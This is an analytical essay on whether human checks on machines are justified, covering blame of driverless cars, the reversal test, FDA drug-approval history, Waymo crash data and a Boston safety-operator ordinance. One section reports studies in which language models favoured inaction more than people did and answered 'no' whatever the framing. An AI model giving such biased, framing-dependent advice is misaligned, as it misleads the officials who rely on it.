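If people think of both machines and human drivers as acting, omission bias can't explain why they would object to a machine that kills fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. To explain that objection, critics need evidence that people judge machines more harshly than humans for the same harm.

*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that people blame automated systems more than human drivers for similar crashes. Chu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 325 Chinese participants read about a partly automated car that killed a pedestrian. On a ten-point scale, blame averaged 7.9 when the automated system had caused the crash and 7.4 when the human driver had, a gap of 0.27 standard deviations. They then wrote a new story, in which a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills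 someone on the pavement. Among 259 Chinese participants, blame averaged 6.7 for a fully automated vehicle and 5.2 for a human driver, a gap of 0.59 standard deviations. They also cite American research in which people judged a driverless car's actions more harmful than a person's, even when bad luck, such as a falling tree, caused the accident.

In both Chinese experiments, the question about the machine referred to both the automated driving system and its manufacturer, so participants were comparing a company with an individual driver. People might reasonably expect more of the company, because it has months to prepare its software for a swerving car and a driver has about a second to react. Chu and colleagues leave open whether the harsher judgement is a prejudice. They say it might reflect sensible doubts about a new technology or a suitably higher standard for machines, or put useful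 pressure on companies to improve them.

People also want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers before they accept them. Peng Liu, who co-wrote the paper, asked about 500 residents of Tianjin, China, what level of risk they would accept, in a 2019 study with Run Yang and Zhigang Xu. Their answers implied that driverless cars should be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. By that standard, a machine would have to cut the 100 yearly deaths to between 20 and 25, so one that cut them to 60 would fall far short.

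Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan offered a partial explanation in 2021, after three studies with more than 4,500 Americans. Most drivers think they are better than average, so a self-driving car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Many of them must be wrong. But the average includes people who drive drunk or half asleep, so a sober, careful driver can rightly ask for more than a slight improvement on that average before she lets a car drive for her. That is a poor reason to keep the cars from everyone else, because she shares the road with the drunk drivers too.

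### Advice from language models

Officials may also take advice from AI systems with similar leanings. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When breaking a moral rule would have led to better results overall, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 490 people confirmed this and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put. An official who asked whether to lift a human check might therefore get a different recommendation from one who asked whether to keep it.

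Chu and colleagues gave their crash stories to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the supermarket story, GPT-4 rated the machine's blame at 6.7 on average and the human driver's at 3.8, a gap about twice as large as the one among people. GPT-3.5 also blamed the machine more in that story, but not in the earlier one. All these models date from 2024 or before, and companies have since replaced them several times. The results don't establish what current models would recommend, but they are a reason to test those models before relying on their advice about machines.

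### The reversal test

Another way to look for bias is to check whether a person's judgements are consistent. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord considered objections to improving human intelligence by medical means. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* suggests that, because of omission bias, people worry about drugs that might disturb doctors' sleep and forget the patients whom more alert doctors might save.

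Bostrom and Ord's test applies to anything that can be raised or lowered. Someone who thinks raising it would have bad consequences overall should also consider lowering it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she believes the present level is about the best possible and should explain why. If she can't, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

Someone who opposes removing the safety monitor from a driverless taxi could also consider adding a second monitor, or putting attendants back in automatic lifts. Few people would want either, but a supporter of human checks can easily explain why. A second monitor would cost as much as the first and catch far fewer errors, since the first would already have caught most of them. Lifts run in a shaft and have been used safely for decades. They also have mild human checks in the form of alarms and, in many lifts, stop buttons.

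An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so nobody could approve each use. But when American regulators learned that airbags were killing some children and small adults, they let certain owners have off switches fitted. Regulators added this human check after the evidence showed who was in danger, so airbags are a poor example for critics who expect people to find the idea of such a check laughable.

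The test is harder to pass for people who say that two safeguards are always better than one. To be consistent, they should support letting software override human drivers as strongly as they support the reverse. Someone who wants a monitor in every driverless taxi but objects to automatic brakes in her own car needs a different argument for the monitor.

Bostrom and Ord accept several good reasons for preferring the present level. Evolution may have tuned it, as it has tuned the size of the human heart. Changing it may be costly or risky. And some people think a change is good or bad only if it is good or bad for particular individuals, and on that view it matters who gains and who loses. Evolution could not have tuned the supervision of taxis, but the other reasons may all apply. The cost of change is the weakest of them over a long period, because a city pays it once while the machine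 would save 40 lives every year. Risk is the strongest, for the same reasons that waiting is valuable.

They also describe a double reversal test to deal with such reasons. Suppose a shortage of drivers forces the city to let the machine work alone, and yearly deaths fall from 100 to 60. Five years later the drivers come back. Someone who had opposed the machine but would not now restore the old arrangement, which would mean 40 more deaths a year, seems to have been attached to whatever was in place. For human checks, however, a change of mind might be due to evidence, because after five years the city knows that the machine is safe, which it did not know before. The test can reveal a bias only if the city has the same evidence at both points.

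In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel questions whether a preference for the status quo is a fault. He argues that if rationality only requires people's preferences to be consistent with one another, this preference can't be called irrational. If some preferences are better founded than others, he thinks this one may still be justified. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that people have reason to preserve something valuable that already exists, even when they could replace it with something slightly better.

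Nebel's defence applies better to some human checks than to others. A patient might value a long relationship with her doctor in this way and want to keep it even if a machine made slightly fewer mistakes. A paid monitor in a taxi that has never carried a passenger is hard to value in the same way. The people who will die during a delay are also existing things of value, and a conservative of Cohen's kind has as much reason to preserve them as to preserve the doctor's role.

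### Bias in the supporters and error in the rule

Most of these experiments concern vaccines, tennis players and charities, so they show that certain biases exist but don't measure how much those biases explain support for human checks. A more direct experiment would describe the same machine and the same death rates to everyone, but vary who does the job now and what happens if the council does nothing, so that the two biases would lead people to different answers.

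| | People do the job now | The machine works alone now |
|---|---|---|
| **A check applies unless the council votes** | Both biases favour the check | Omission bias favours the check, status quo bias opposes it |
| **No check applies unless the council votes** | Status quo bias favours the check, omission bias opposes it | Both biases oppose the check |

If support differed between the rows or between the columns, critics would have good evidence of bias. If people wanted the check in all four versions, neither bias could explain their support. They might distrust machines or think that a person should answer for decisions about life and death, and critics would have to argue against those reasons.

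If the experiment supported the critics' claim that bias drives support for human checks, public support for a check would be weak evidence that the check was wise, just as a guilty verdict is weak evidence of guilt if the jurors disliked the defendant's face. The check might still be wise. An official who waits to see whether a machine has a dangerous fault may be counting every death equally, whether the machine or the delay causes it. The strength of her reasons depends partly on whether she has the numbers right, but not on whether other people are biased.

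Critics of human checks have biases too. Baron and Ritov found that some people are biased towards action, and a company that has spent years building a machine is unlikely to underrate it. An official who suspects bias on either side can compare the expected deaths with and without the check, counting every death equally. If the check leads to fewer deaths, the case for it doesn't depend on omission bias. If it leads to more, its supporters have to say what else justifies it and how many lives they think that is worth.

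## What the record of drug approval shows

Critics of human checks on machines take much of their evidence from medicine, where researchers have been trying to count the victims of delayed drug approval since the early 1970s. Congress made American drug law much stricter in 1962, and the FDA began to work faster in the 1990s, so the record covers changes in both directions.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

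From 1938, American companies had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1961 doctors in West Germany noticed an epidemic of birth defects among babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a tranquilliser, during pregnancy. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because the FDA had postponed its decision. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) estimates that American approval might have led to another 10,000 to 19,000 victims.

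Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe and gave the FDA control over experiments on people. The amendments also ended automatic approval. As the Competitive Enterprise Institute explains, a drug used to reach the market unless the FDA refused it, but since 1962 it has had to wait until the FDA finds it safe and effective. Officials could now block a drug by doing nothing, so an official with omission bias would have grown more cautious for that reason alone.

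Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call the new law a second and worse disaster. They say it has caused deaths for six decades and would have done little or nothing to prevent the first disaster. Proof that thalidomide calmed people would not have shown that it harmed their babies. More safety testing might also have missed the danger, as 13 of 22 later animal experiments did. Gieringer thinks the FDA was largely lucky, because the evidence came from Europeans who were taking the drug while the agency delayed. If every country had been equally cautious, waiting might have produced no evidence.

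But requiring proof that a drug works can also protect people from dangers nobody foresees. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, gave an example in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974). In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors gave pregnant women a drug called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 a researcher showed that their daughters had a much higher rate of vaginal cancer. No ordinary safety test would have revealed a harm that took 15 to 20 years to appear, but controlled trials easily showed that DES didn't prevent miscarriages. Even Gieringer, who wants to abolish compulsory approval, accepts that DES would have failed the 1962 effectiveness test.

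### Missing drugs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's cost. He counted an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient between 1951 and 1962, but 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He valued the missing drugs by companies' sales, reasoning that people pay for medicines they find useful. Gieringer reports that Peltzman put the cost to consumers at $350 million to $450 million, and the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market at about $100 million.

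Economists published critiques of Peltzman's study, including *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975). One weakness Gieringer mentions is that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole fall in new drugs. Another is that he treated revenue as a measure of health, although worthless patent medicines have often sold very well.

Schmidt disputed the first assumption. He showed senators that the fall had begun in the late 1950s, before the law, and that there had also been a fall in England, France and Germany. FDA staff had also rated every new drug since 1950 by how much it improved on existing treatments. They found that drugs offering a modest or important gain had been introduced at a fairly steady rate since the mid-1950s, and that most of the fall was in drugs offering little or no gain.

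If the FDA's staff were right, the law mainly kept out drugs that few patients would miss. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman had concluded instead that it halved the number of new drugs without making ineffective ones any less common. They disagreed partly because Peltzman let buyers judge a drug's value, while the staff judged it themselves. The staff were assessing their own agency's record, so they were hardly neutral, and they called their ratings tentative. A later study by Steven Wiggins, which used only data from the 1970s, attributed a 60 per cent fall in new drugs to regulation. The law probably kept some drugs off the market, but their number and value remain uncertain.

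William Wardell, a professor of pharmacology, compared the drugs that doctors could prescribe in the United States and Britain. Comparing the two countries helped account for any worldwide slowdown in new drugs, which would have affected both. Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs to choose from than British doctors. In 1980, *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that approval took 20 months on average and that other countries had approved some important drugs sooner.

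Schmidt answered that every country lacked drugs that others had. Of 590 drugs sold across five other countries but not in the United States, Britain had 32 per cent, and no country had more than 48 per cent. He said only one of the missing drugs, a treatment for a bone disease, was a breakthrough with no equally effective American alternative, but conceded that some of the others offered real but modest gains.

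Even people who thought there was a problem disagreed about which drugs mattered. Wardell identified 100 important drugs that Americans couldn't get, and the industry analyst Paul de Haen identified 110, but only 26 appeared on both lists.

### Counting the dead

Gieringer tried to avoid these disputes by estimating deaths directly. With advice from doctors, he judged how much new drugs had reduced death rates from eleven diseases between 1950 and 1977. His estimate was 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year for every 100,000 people. In a country of about 200 million, the lower figure means 100,000 fewer deaths a year by 1977.

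He then asked what would have happened if all the drugs had arrived a year later. Each year's death rate would have been the country's actual rate a year earlier, so the extra deaths in any year would equal that year's improvement. Over the 27 years, the extra deaths would add up to the whole improvement of 100,000, or about 37,000 a decade. The higher figure gives 76,000 a decade.

Approval times for important drugs averaged between 8 and 19 months in the reports he used. He scaled his results to those delays, left tuberculosis out of the lower figures, and estimated that the delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade. He also compared American drug accidents with those in countries that regulated less strictly, and estimated that the FDA prevented about 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, including people who were disabled but survived.

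The calculation depends on the assumption that a month's delay in approval postpones all of a drug's later benefits by a month. Gieringer admits that this may be wrong for blood-pressure drugs, which account for about three-quarters of his total by reducing deaths from high blood pressure and strokes. Doctors rarely used these drugs for many years, until a public campaign in the early 1970s. If the campaign determined when people benefited, earlier approval would have saved few lives.

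Leaving out those two causes of death reduces the number of deaths from a one-year delay to between 8,000 and 22,000 a decade, and from an eight-month delay to between 5,000 and 15,000. These figures are much closer to the number of casualties Gieringer thinks the FDA prevented. He replies that the agency may itself have slowed the drugs' spread by approving them at first only for severe cases and restricting what companies could say about them.

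His most striking example concerns beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks. A study published seven months earlier had shown that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, it could have prevented about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths during those seven months of FDA review. But Wardell said there had been evidence since 1974 that beta-blockers could prevent second heart attacks. Counting from that year gives a delay of seven years and a toll of 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

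The larger figure is twelve times the smaller one only because it counts from an earlier date. It correctly measures the FDA's mistake only if the evidence in 1974 should already have convinced a reasonable official, and if doctors would have prescribed the drugs widely before the decisive study. Doctors could already legally give heart-attack patients another beta-blocker, propranolol, which had been on the American market since 1968. Gieringer says they were usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but many may also have been waiting for better proof.

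The FDA was cautious because it feared that long-term use of beta-blockers might cause tumours. At the 1974 U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson read out the case against releasing the beta-blocker oxprenolol. A related drug, practolol, had been associated with cancer in animals, two expert committees wanted more tests, and patients could already take propranolol. Murray Weiner, a drug-company executive, replied that practolol caused tumours only in one peculiar strain of animals and that tests of oxprenolol had been clean. He thought the agency had followed "a thin line of a possible harmful effect" and guaranteed the loss of a useful effect.

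Practolol did turn out to be dangerous to people. It led to about 1,000 injury claims in Britain, where doctors discovered its side effects only after patients had taken it for a combined 250,000 years. Its maker never applied to sell it in the United States, so the FDA deserves only limited credit for keeping it off the market. If Gieringer's figures for timolol are even roughly right, the benefits of approving beta-blockers sooner would still have far outweighed the harm from practolol.

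### Who blames the regulator

Critics say such delays happen because officials are blamed only for the deaths people can see. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, gives an example that supports them. In the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, his supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

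Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drugs bureau, said something similar to the senators in 1974. He called it "completely stupid" to think that officials known to the public wanted another thalidomide on their consciences. Schmidt said in his written statement that in difficult cases the agency would "knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". This open commitment shows that the FDA leaned towards refusing drugs, but not that it was too cautious.

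The same hearing also produced evidence of pressure to approve drugs. The day before, the committee had heard from ten current FDA employees and one former one. In Senator Edward Kennedy's summary, they complained that staff who opposed approving drugs were harassed and transferred, and that managers questioned their judgement only when they recommended refusal. Schmidt and Crout denied treating approvals and refusals differently. But Crout explained that a letter of approval was easy to write, while a refusal had to list a drug's deficiencies and could face a challenge in court. Companies that lose money because of a delay are easy to identify and have lawyers to act for them.

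Patients waiting for drugs can also be visible, as they were when they campaigned for faster access during the AIDS epidemic. *Regulatory Concerns Fuel Hunger in Congress for FDA Reform* (2008) credits the public outcry with the reforms of the 1990s. The FDA told Congress in 1996 that it had been the first regulator to approve five of the six antiviral drugs then used against AIDS.

*Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues* (Brennan, 2016) describes a Senate hearing at which the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, urged the FDA to approve a treatment. Later that year the agency approved Exondys 51 for the disease. According to *Rethinking Innovation at FDA* (Sachs, Price and Zettler), the main trial had twelve patients and no control group, and the FDA's advisers had recommended against approval. One of the agency's reasons for approving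 the drug was that the company might otherwise run out of money to study it and similar drugs.

In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced protein deposits in the brain, although the agency's advisers doubted that this would help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. Fortune (2022) reported that congressional investigators spent 18 months on the case and called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Congress punished a visible approval, as the critics would expect, but fear of such an investigation had not prevented the approval.

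The incentive argument, that fear of blame delays approval, therefore seems truer of drugs like timolol than of drugs like Exondys 51. A family that knows the name of the disease and the drug can lobby for approval, but people who will have a second heart attack next year don't know who they are, so nobody organises them.

### What happened when reviews became faster

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs and in return required it to work faster. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the law shortened reviews by 6 to 7 per cent a year in its first period. Government auditors found that by 1994 the FDA was already faster than its British counterpart, so Wardell's comparison is out of date.

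In the most favourable study of the change, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They considered about 56,000 years an extreme upper limit on the loss from unsafe drugs, according to NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. Like Peltzman, they inferred the benefits from drug sales. Their figure for harm covers only drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, so it leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on the market.

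Chorniy and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether faster reviews make drugs less safe. Three studies found that faster reviews had no effect on how many drugs companies withdrew, but withdrawals are rare and extreme events. Mary Olson looked at reported side effects instead and found, in several papers, that faster reviews were associated with more of them. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no such relationship. Neither result is conclusive, because doctors and patients choose what to report.

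Deadlines may also have led to safety problems. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran* (2025) cites a later study of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 that found the same pattern. That study also found more safety problems among drugs with "accelerated approval", which companies can obtain by showing an effect on a measure, such as a blood test result or a scan, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. These drugs often treat more serious diseases, which may explain part of the difference. If the cause is officials rushing to finish, more staff might be a better remedy than a stricter standard.

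Heart-rhythm drugs are a counterexample to the critics' claim that wrongful approval corrects itself. In the 1980s doctors gave them to heart-attack survivors on the theory that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden deaths. The first results of a trial of that theory, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), appeared in 1989. Patients who took either of two approved drugs, encainide or flecainide, died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo. Doctors had not noticed the extra deaths because heart-attack survivors often die of heart trouble anyway. Like deaths from delay, these deaths could be detected only statistically, which in this case took a randomised trial.

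The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Both are too common for a doctor to trace a single case to a particular pill.

*The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century* (Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts, 2016) proposes that the FDA approve a drug once a company has shown that it is safe and acts on the disease, and let doctors discover later whether patients live longer. CAST is also a problem for this proposal, because the heart-rhythm drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths among patients.

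A slow regulator may also discourage companies from developing drugs, and nobody can count the deaths those drugs would have prevented. Chorniy and colleagues found that companies had, on average, one fewer drug in development for a kind of disease when reviews of earlier drugs for it had taken three months longer. They acknowledge that the delay may not be the cause, because some diseases may both deter companies and lengthen reviews.

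### A standard of proof for each disease

Vahid Montazerhodjat, Leah Isakov and Andrew Lo asked how strict a regulator should be if its only aim is to do the least harm. A useless drug will sometimes look effective in a trial by chance, and regulators commonly set the standard so that 2.5 per cent of useless drugs pass. A stricter standard also rejects more drugs that work, so the best standard depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how many of the drugs in trials work.

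Suppose 2,000 drugs are tested and half of them work. Each drug's trial would detect a working drug 90 per cent of the time under the usual standard. Suppose also that, for a deadly disease with no treatment, rejecting a working drug does 10 units of harm and approving a useless one does 1 because of its side effects. For a mild disease, the two figures are swapped.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected | Total harm, deadly disease | Total harm, mild disease |
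|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 180 | 10 | 280 | 1,810 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 100 | 1,025 | 350 |
| 1% | 10 | 180 | 1,810 | 280 |

The usual standard is too strict for the deadly disease and slightly too lenient for the mild one. In this example, the standard would be best only if approving a useless drug did three times as much harm as rejecting a working one. Montazerhodjat, Isakov and Lo reached a similar conclusion for real diseases, finding a single standard too strict for some and too lenient for others. Gulfo and colleagues cite an early version of that work to support the claim that fear has made the FDA too cautious, but it supports this only for some diseases.

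Delaying approval does more harm during an epidemic, just as it does when a disease is deadly. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economic study, concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

The analysis is limited because a lenient standard may attract weaker drugs. If only one drug in ten worked, instead of one in two, the best standard for the deadly disease would approve about 6 per cent of useless drugs rather than 18 per cent. A regulator that relaxed its standard for a disease would therefore have to keep checking the quality of the drugs companies submitted.

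### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Critics still say that the FDA rejects too many drugs. In March 2026, *Blocking Breakthroughs*, by the campaign group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, called the agency far too rigid, citing companies it had turned away for testing a drug in only one region or for minor manufacturing problems. The group also found that when the FDA and its scientific advisers disagreed, the agency was far more likely to refuse a drug than approve it. This is evidence that the FDA is cautious, but it doesn't show whether the agency or its advisers were right.

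Ramachandran, a doctor and researcher at Yale, told senators in October 2025 that standards had fallen. The FDA used to require at least two good trials, but two-thirds of the drugs it approved in 2024 relied on a single main trial, compared with less than a third in 2011. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Relying on one trial raises the risk of approving a useless drug by less than this if the company has other good evidence, which the FDA says it requires.

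In July 2026 Daniel Aaron and Avery Emery argued in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Innovation Politics at the FDA* that the FDA's low standards for cancer drugs had drawn companies towards developing them. They wrote that the average new cancer drug extends life by two or three months and costs $283,000 at launch. They accept that the FDA is rigorous in other areas.

These complaints are compatible, because an agency can be too strict about factories and foreign trials while requiring too little evidence that drugs help patients live longer. Anyone who cites the FDA as proof that regulators are too cautious needs to specify which drugs and which decade they mean.

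### Where the comparison with machines fails

The record supports part of the case against human checks. Delaying a treatment that works can kill thousands of people, and officials have admitted to leaning towards refusal. But FDA approval determines whether anyone may sell a product, while a human check applies to a machine's individual decisions. The nearest medical equivalent of a human check is the prescription, which requires a doctor to approve each patient's use of a drug. Peltzman, Wardell and Gieringer estimated the harm from keeping drugs off the market, not from requiring prescriptions. Their work is most relevant to a check so burdensome that it keeps the machine out of use.

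A drug also stays the same over time. The timolol that passed its trial in 1981 was the same substance as the timolol of 1974, so researchers could use the later result to estimate the harm from the earlier delay. The software in a driverless car changes with every update, so this year's safety record is weak evidence about a version that officials held back five years ago. An update can also introduce a fault long after approval. But a company can repair faulty software, while a drug company can only change the dose, add a warning or withdraw the drug.

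Researchers in a drug trial assign the treatment at random, which is how CAST could show that the drugs caused the extra deaths. A taxi company chooses where and when its cars drive, so the cars' crash rate may be low because the software is good or because the streets are easy, and researchers have to separate the two effects afterwards.

Drugs can harm people other than the patients who accept their risks, just as taxis can harm pedestrians who never agreed to theirs. Thalidomide and DES harmed children whose mothers had taken the drugs, and overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant infections that spread to other people. Gieringer would replace compulsory approval with clear warnings and let patients decide. He thinks warnings to pregnant women may be why nothing like thalidomide has happened again. These warnings work because the mother can decline the drug for her child's sake as well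 as her own. A warning in a taxi might help the passenger but wouldn't protect pedestrians.

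## What the record of driverless cars and medical AI shows

Driverless taxis and human drivers use the same streets at the same time, so researchers can compare their crashes per mile. In medicine, experimenters can give the same cases to a doctor, to an AI system and to the two together. These comparisons test the critics' first premise, that the machine alone does less harm, more directly than the history of drug approval can. Some also measure what the person adds to the machine's performance.

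### RAND's case against waiting

In 2017 companies were testing small fleets of driverless cars with trained drivers behind the wheel, and American officials were debating how safe such a car should be before it went on sale. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, built a model to estimate how the answer would affect the number of road deaths. They compared selling cars that were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

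RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares selling driverless cars early with waiting, across 500 modeled scenarios. The scenarios varied in how quickly people replaced their old cars, how quickly driverless cars improved, how much more people drove, and whether ordinary cars became safer too. Selling early saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them.

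In one scenario, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and do 80 per cent of the country's driving by 2060. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers then switch to them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

The first cars sold account for few of the extra lives saved. If cars that were 10 per cent safer did 5 per cent of the driving in a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, they would prevent about 185 of those deaths. Most of the gain comes later, because an early start gives people longer to switch and the cars improve faster as their software learns from the miles they drive. If the software does learn this way, a regulator who holds the cars back until they are safer also delays some of that improvement.

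Events have followed neither scenario. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and Waymo, the largest American operator, runs its cars as taxis. Its fleet has driven about 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which is less than Americans drive in an hour, and by the company's own count it already crashes far less often than human drivers do. Driverless cars evidently could become much better than people without first spreading across the country. They did need some practice on public streets, so the history supports starting small more than selling millions of cars that are barely better than the average driver.

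Kalra didn't recommend the lowest standard either. She thought the right one was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. (Her husband ran a company that made driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the report.)

One company did close after such a crash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi then dragged her 20 feet as it drove to the kerb. Regulators fined Cruise for not being fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors shut the company down in December 2024.

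### How much safer Waymo's cars are

According to Waymo's latest figures, which run to June 2026, its robotaxis had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or worse, and 93 per cent fewer injuring pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

These are the company's own calculations. Outsiders have examined parts of the record, but seldom without Waymo's help. In a 2024 paper written with Waymo staff, the insurer Swiss Re studied claims over 25 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Waymo also cites dozens of peer-reviewed articles, which its employees co-wrote. The German firm TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo's remote staff assist the cars and found that it met industry standards, but the audit did not check the crash rate.

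In January 2026, the transport writer David Zipper reported the doubts of independent researchers in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). He quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis and wanted the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes data on its crashes and where they happen, and it does release more than its rivals. A spokesman for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, said nobody could draw any conclusion about Tesla's or Zoox's taxis from what those companies had released.

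Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, raised a more specific problem. Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers. If a driverless taxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, it averages half a person. An ordinary taxi with the same passengers also has a driver, so it averages one and a half. Even if the two crashed equally often, the driverless taxi would have two-thirds fewer injured occupants.

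Some of that is a real benefit, because a driver who isn't there can't be hurt, and requiring a safety operator in every car would put one more person at risk. But it also means a fall in injuries overstates how well the software drives. The figure for pedestrians avoids this problem, since the number of people inside a car doesn't affect whether it hits someone outside. That figure is probably the best single piece of evidence in Waymo's favour.

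The record also may not show how safe the cars are on their own, because Waymo's cars can call on remote staff when they get into difficulty. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that safety claims mean little without details of this "human babysitting", and Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua much the same. Critics can therefore use the 270 million miles to argue that a car doesn't need a person inside it, but not that it can do without human help altogether.

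### Too few miles to compare deaths

The official US rate for 2023 was 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about one every 80 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about 3.4 deaths over 270 million miles. The table compares that figure with the deaths expected from a fleet that cut the rate by 80 per cent.

| Miles driven | Expected deaths, human drivers | Expected deaths, fleet 80 per cent safer |
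|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 270 million | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 billion | 25 | 5 |

The first row is roughly where Waymo stood when Zipper wrote. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this was higher than the national rate per mile. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or more deaths over that distance nearly half the time, while a fleet 80 per cent safer would do so only about 4 per cent of the time.

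That comparison makes Waymo look worse than an equally safe human driver, because it counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo and sets the total against the national number of deaths per mile. Suppose two cars each drive 80 million miles and then collide, killing one person. Together they have one death in 160 million miles, yet each has been in a fatal crash after only 80 million. In one of the two Waymo crashes, the Waymo was among several vehicles hit in a seven-car pile-up.

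Even a fairer count wouldn't settle the question at 270 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet no safer than people would have one death or none about 15 per cent of the time, and a fleet 80 per cent safer would have two or more about as often. Koopman thinks clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles. The first fleet would then be expected to have 25 deaths and the second 5, a gap so wide that the two would hardly ever have similar totals by chance. Waymo would have to double its total three more times to get there. Its director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that the company hasn't yet driven far enough for statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

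An official has to decide before then, and she has good reason to think the cars also kill fewer people. Most fatal crashes are worse versions of serious-injury crashes, which are down by 95 per cent. The inference would fail if the cars had a rare and deadly fault that seldom caused lesser injuries. Software updates make such a fault harder to rule out, and Koopman suggests companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they had been driving past stopped school buses, and Cummings suggested a flawed update might be the cause.

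### A safety operator in Boston

The Boston proposal would require the most expensive kind of human check, a person in every driverless taxi. Councillors Henry Santana and Erin Murphy sponsored the ordinance, which went to committee on 6 August 2025, according to the City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*. Driverless taxis would have to stay off the streets until the city had studied their effects, including those on drivers' jobs. An advisory committee would then recommend whether to allow them. If the mayor issued permits, every car would still need a "human safety operator" on board who could take over.

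Its supporters are open about wanting to protect jobs. Reason (2025) reports that four labour organisations, including the Teamsters and the App Drivers Union, would have seats on the advisory committee. GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025) quotes Murphy as saying at a July 2025 rally that the taxis would "tear into" the lives of drivers and their families. The Teamsters (2025) put public safety first in their own statement, followed by communities and livelihoods.

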